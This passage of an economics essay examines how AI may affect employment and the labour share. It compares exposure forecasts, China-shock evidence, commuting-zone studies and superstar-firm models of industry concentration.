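Both maps could be accurate, because EIG averages exposure over all workers while Chakravorti estimates jobs lost. For example, 18% of workers in a technology hub might have jobs in which AI can do 80% of the tasks, compared with 5% of workers in a factory city. If AI could do 30% of the tasks in every other job, average exposure would be 39% in the hub and 32.5% in the factory city, a ratio of 1.2. But if AI eliminated only the highly exposed jobs, the hub would lose 3.6 times as large a share of its employment. It would lose an even larger share of its income,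 because those jobs tend to pay well.

The two forecasts differ mainly in how they get from exposure to job loss. EIG's map makes sense if every exposed task slightly reduces employment, and Chakravorti's makes sense if jobs survive until AI can do nearly all of their tasks. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, and EIG says that no evidence exists on how much exposure puts a job at risk.

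EIG's other main argument is that workers exposed to AI should cope, because many of them are well paid and well-paid workers came through the China shock almost unharmed. It counts 5% of workers, about 6 million, as highly exposed to the China shock, and most of them had no education beyond high school. Its broadest AI group contains the 27% of workers who could hand at least half of their tasks to AI. Most have a bachelor's degree, and 43% are in the top third of earners.

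I think this is the weakest part of EIG's case, because the well-paid workers escaped by moving to firms that did not compete with China. An accountant at a shoe factory could become an accountant at a hospital, because imports had reduced demand for American shoes but not for accounting. AI could reduce demand for accounting at both employers. Even in the China shock, import exposure reduced employment among people with some college education, though by a bit less than half as much as among everyone else, according to the 2015 comparison.

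Changing jobs protected well-paid workers from Chinese imports, but early data suggest that this is getting harder for workers exposed to AI. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, workers with high AI exposure and adoption have had larger drops than others in their rates of finding and switching jobs. They have also changed what they do within their jobs more often, so some may be adapting without changing jobs.

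### Whether scarce hardware will slow AI down

EIG concedes that AI would be far more disruptive if it displaced people much faster than imports did. But it argues that replacing millions of workers takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, that data centres take time to build, and that equipment prices are already surging.

How long that constraint lasts depends on how fast capacity grows. Suppose today's hardware can run enough AI agents to do the work of 100,000 people, and capacity quadruples every year. The agents could then do the work of 1.6 million people after two years and 6.4 million after three. Chinese goods, by comparison, took 16 years to go from 0.6% to 4.6% of American spending on goods, less than an eightfold rise.

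Actual growth could be slower, and capacity is only an upper limit on displacement. Companies have to reorganise before agents can replace anyone, and much of the hardware will do things that no employee did before. Still, if capacity grows at anything like that pace, a shortage of chips would delay displacement by a few years but would not make it gentle. EIG's argument about monetary policy is better. Lower interest rates could do little for a few towns that had lost their furniture industry, but they can support spending when the whole country loses jobs at once.

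### Commuting-zone studies of AI

Two studies have applied the China-shock design to AI directly, using data from before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2024), Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues studied 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. No official figures on AI use went back that far, so they measured adoption by the growth of occupations that require machine-learning software, such as data scientist. To separate the effects of AI from those of local booms, they predicted each zone's adoption from its industries in 1980 and the national growth of AI-related jobs in those industries.

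They estimate that AI adoption lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points, compared with no adoption. About three-quarters of the people who lost work left the labour force instead of looking for another job, much as in the China shock. Low-skilled and production workers lost the most, while employment rose among the top tenth of earners and in occupations that require a science or engineering degree.

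Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI by the share of firms that use it and found a similar pattern for 2010 to 2021. The employment rate in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by 1.25 percentage points more than in one at the 25th, and wages fell by 3% more. Per decade, the employment gap is about 1.1 points, the same as the 2013 China paper implies for 2000 to 2007.

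Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI's effects resemble those of Chinese imports more than those of computers, because exposed places lost employment overall. They also contradict the idea that AI mainly threatens graduates. But AI-related occupations made up only about 0.2% of US employment in 2020, so it is hard to believe that the AI of the 2010s did as much relative damage as Chinese imports. The measures may partly pick up other changes in the same industries.

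Bonfiglioli and colleagues tested for this. Their result held when they accounted for imports, robots and investment in software and computers, and AI adoption did not predict employment changes before 2000. But a simple comparison of zones that adopted more AI with zones that adopted less gives an effect only about 15% as large as their main estimate. They argue that booming places adopt more AI, which hides the damage. That is plausible, but it means most of the estimated harm depends on their method for predicting adoption.

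Huang also built a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effect from the regional gap. The result depends on how much AI cuts costs. If it cuts them by 27%, one more adopting firm in every thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points, because cheaper production increases incomes and demand. If the savings are small, the same adoption lowers the rate by as much as 0.20 points.

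## Superstar firms and who gains from AI

People can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller part of the economy's income. Economists measure this with the labour share, the part of a firm's or country's income that goes to workers. In the United States it has been falling for decades. Dorn's work on superstar firms offers one explanation, and some economists expect AI to push the share down further by favouring a few leading companies.

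### How the labour share can fall when most firms stay the same

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start from a formula for a single firm:

labour share = α ÷ markup

The markup is the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. The number α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. If α is 0.7, a firm whose price equals that cost pays 70% of its income to workers, and one that charges 1.75 times that cost pays 40%.

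Larger firms tend to have higher markups, because they produce more cheaply and pass only part of the saving on to customers. They can also spread fixed labour costs over more sales, and another version of the model adds a second term to the formula to account for this. Head-office staff who cost $1 million a year take up 20% of a firm's income if it earns $5 million, but only 2% if it earns $50 million.

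Suppose two firms each earn half of an industry's income, and one pays 70% of it to workers while the other pays 40%, so the industry's labour share is 55%. Customers then switch until the first firm earns 30% of the income and the second 70%. The labour share falls to 49% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%), although neither firm has cut anyone's pay or bought a machine.

Autor and colleagues measured how much of the real decline happened this way using the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover six sectors with about 80% of employment and GDP. They separated the change at the average surviving firm, counting every firm equally, from the effect of business moving between surviving firms. In the two-firm example, the movement of customers accounts for all six points.

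In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added (roughly sales minus the cost of materials) fell by 16.1 percentage points. Business moving between surviving firms accounted for 13.2 points and a fall in the average surviving firm's payroll share for 2.9, while the effects of firms opening and closing cancelled out. When benefits such as health insurance are counted as payroll, movement between firms explains the entire fall.

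The census has no data on value added outside manufacturing, so the next table uses payroll as a percentage of sales. It shows changes in percentage points from 1982 to 2012 (from 1992 in the last two rows). Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Sales moving between survivors | Firms opening and closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
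| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

In all six sectors, sales moved towards firms that spend less of their revenue on pay. But the overall share of revenue spent on pay barely changed in wholesale and services, and it rose in finance, where the data are poor. The large drop was in manufacturing, although national accounts show a clearer decline in other sectors too.

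The result also depends on giving small and large firms equal weight. When Autor and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, declines within firms mattered more, mainly at the largest ones. So the leading firms probably gained market share while also paying a smaller share of their income to workers.

The size of rising concentration's contribution is much less certain. Autor and colleagues estimate that it can account for about half of the decline outside finance, but only a tenth of the decline in manufacturing. They call all their estimates of this kind "highly speculative".

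### Why the leaders pulled ahead

In the 2020 model, superstar firms grow because competition gets tougher, for instance when customers can easily compare prices online. Inefficient firms close and their customers go to efficient ones. But the surviving firms also cut their markups, which raises each firm's labour share. The overall labour share falls only if the shift of sales to the leading firms outweighs this effect, which in the model requires the most productive firms to be far enough ahead of the rest.

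In the superstar firm model, tougher competition should lower the labour share if AI widens the gap between the best firms and the others. If AI instead helps weaker firms catch up, the same model can predict a rise in the labour share.

Some economists think the leading firms grew because American regulators stopped enforcing competition law properly, which would also produce high markups and a low labour share. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were stricter, and that the industries becoming more concentrated had faster growth in patents and productivity. This is good evidence that weak enforcement is not the only cause. But as they concede, a firm could still win customers by being better and then use its position to keep rivals out. Among the 500 largest listed US firms, the proportion that had already been in the group five years earlier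 rose from 66% in 2000 to 82% in 2015, which fits either account.

Economists have also blamed the fall in labour's share of income on cheaper machines, weaker unions and trade. The China shock is a poor explanation for the fall within manufacturing. Industries that faced more Chinese imports cut their payrolls, but their sales and value added fell even more, so their labour share tended to rise.

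Others question how much the labour share fell. The figure depends on how statisticians treat housing, the self-employed, and business owners who pay themselves in profits instead of wages. One study found that the share would have fallen little if statisticians counted firms' spending on software and other intangible assets as a running cost instead of an investment. Autor and colleagues reply that this accounting choice cannot explain why payroll fell relative to sales, or why that ratio fell most where concentration rose most.

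### Selling AI and using it

AI could increase concentration among the companies that sell it or among the firms that use it, and commentators who warn that AI will create superstars often fail to distinguish the two. A few AI companies could dominate the market for models while thousands of small shops use those models to compete with big chains. Or AI could become a cheap commodity, and the big chains could still make the best use of it. The 2020 paper measures concentration across hundreds of ordinary industries, so it is mainly a guide to concentration among the firms that use AI.

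Powerful AI sellers could lower the labour share even if no firm using AI took market share from its competitors. For example, suppose small translation agencies together earn $10 million and pay $7 million of it to translators. They then spend $2 million of that $7 million on AI subscriptions instead, and the AI company pays $0.4 million of it to its own staff. Ignoring the AI company's other costs, workers now receive $5.4 million of the same $10 million, so the labour share has dropped from 70% to 54% even though the translation industry is no more concentrated.

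*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) connects the two markets in a theoretical model. AI narrows the gap between skilled and less skilled workers. In a customer-support study they cite, it raised the rate at which novices resolved problems by 35% and did almost nothing for top performers. When skill is less scarce, more of the value goes to whoever owns what AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power or a distribution network. In their model, this can increase inequality if AI is proprietary and expensive to deploy, while gains spread more widely if it is a commodity. Chen and Meng say they have identified a mechanism and cannot predict which outcome will occur.

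Cheap models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, make the commodity outcome more plausible. A translation agency that can switch AI suppliers in an afternoon will not pay much for AI, and competition should pass most of the savings on to its clients. But competition between AI suppliers mainly limits their own profits. A supermarket chain that uses the same model as the corner shop still has the advantage of its warehouses and customer data. If AI assistants also make shoppers better at finding the lowest price, they could send even more business to the most efficient firms, as in the 2020 paper's model.

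### Whether AI favours large users

Early evidence linked AI to greater industry concentration. Babina and co-authors found that between 2010 and 2018 large US firms were more likely to invest in AI and to grow because of it, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Hampole and colleagues also found that firms that adopted AI grew faster.

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated the industry comparison with newer data. They measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and concentration by the sales of listed firms. From 2010 to 2018, in industries where AI hiring rose by one standard deviation more, the top firm's share of industry sales grew by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.

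These are correlations, and job advertisements are a better measure of AI use for the earlier period. A company that built its own prediction software in 2015 had to hire specialists, while one that gives its staff a chatbot today may not need any. Some of the link may have vanished because job advertisements no longer show which companies use AI.

Firooz and colleagues propose a more interesting explanation. In their model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so at first only large, productive firms find it worthwhile. When AI becomes cheaper, two things happen:

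- Firms that already use AI use more of it and take customers from the rest.
- Smaller firms begin to adopt it and win some customers back.

Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to rise as firms adopt AI until about 15% of them use it, and then to fall as newcomers' gains begin to outweigh those of existing users. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of US businesses were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, so the researchers expect concentration to fall from now on.

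A three-point gap may not justify that much confidence. The model, fitted to the US economy, has an adoption rate of 15.2%, which puts it almost exactly at the peak of the curve. The paper also cites a survey of senior executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms were using AI, so the position on the curve depends on what counts as adoption.

The rise and fall still occurs when firms can use their own data to improve their AI, which gives large firms an extra advantage. But the model compares settled states of the economy and does not follow firms over time, so it could miss a lead that builds up over several years. It also assumes that new AI producers can enter the market whenever it is profitable, so it is of little use for predicting what happens if three or four laboratories control the best models.

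Even if smaller firms catch up, workers may not get a larger share. In the model, average markups eventually fall if adoption spreads because AI becomes easier to install, but they keep rising if it spreads because AI itself gets cheaper or better, since users' costs then fall faster than their prices. In the data, markups rose more in both periods in industries with more AI hiring, and by the 2020 formula a higher markup means a lower labour share.

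### How the gains have been divided

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) provides the most direct estimate so far of who has gained from AI. Johnston and Makridis used records covering nearly all US employers to compare the same industry in different states. They classed an industry as more exposed to AI in states where it employed more people before the pandemic in occupations whose tasks AI can do or assist. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7% and lowered the labour share, and that employment grew only where AI requires human collaboration.

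In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston give a larger rise in output of about 10% by 2024, together with a 4.8% rise in total pay. If an industry starts with output of $100 and pays $60 to workers, output grows by $10 and pay by $2.88. Workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 60 cents of each dollar before. The labour share falls from 60% to 57.2%. (The article calls this a fall of five percentage points, but on its own figures it is about 5 *percent*, or 2.8 points.)

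The 29 cents is a rough number. With the same rise in pay but 7% more output, workers would get 41 cents. The remainder also has to cover equipment that wears out, so it is not all profit. The effects begin in 2021, when few firms used generative AI. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. But an industry may also have coped better with the pandemic in states where it had more office workers, and their controls for statewide and industry-wide changes would not remove that difference.

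Their result also doesn't show that superstar firms are responsible. Industry totals can look the same whether every firm keeps more of its income or customers move to firms that already kept more.

A smaller labour share need not mean lower pay. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives the example of an economy in which income per person grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60% of all income. If AI raised growth to 5%, the labour share could fall to about 45% after ten years and workers would still earn as much on average as they would have without AI. This calculation assumes the faster growth and covers only average pay, so some workers could still earn less.

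In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share also raised output per hour. Their argument assumes competitive markets. If firms lower the share by using market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, because workers lose part of the income without the gain in productivity. The dispute over why superstar firms grew therefore matters for wages, since the same fall in the labour share could accompany either a rise or a fall in pay.

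Some workers may also gain far more than others. *Patenting with the stars*, a Brookings working paper that Autor co-wrote, covers eight decades of patents by the largest US firms. Their inventions were more likely than other firms' to make workers more useful instead of replacing them, but mostly in high-paid occupations. Inventions that help middle-skilled workers have also lost market value, though their social value has risen. The firms best able to develop them therefore have less reason to do so, which is discouraging for Autor's hope that AI will rebuild middle-skilled work.

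### The record low of 2026

The US labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in government statistics going back to 1947, as Roytburg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. Corporate profit margins reached a record at the same time. This could look like the superstar pattern repeating itself with AI.

The labour share was falling long before generative AI could have affected it. Autor and Kausik cite official figures that show a drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the recent decline also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restrained hiring after the pandemic, though he expects AI to increase concentration. A single national figure also has no comparison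 group, so it cannot isolate AI's effect.

Even if AI did contribute, it may not have done so through superstar firms. *Generative AI* (2025), an article on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues that AI could permanently make labour less important in production, even with full employment. In the 2020 formula, α would then fall at ordinary firms, without customers having to switch firms. Firm-level data could help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is replacing labour throughout the economy, the labour share should fall at the average firm, whereas between 1982 and 2012 it rose there in most sectors.
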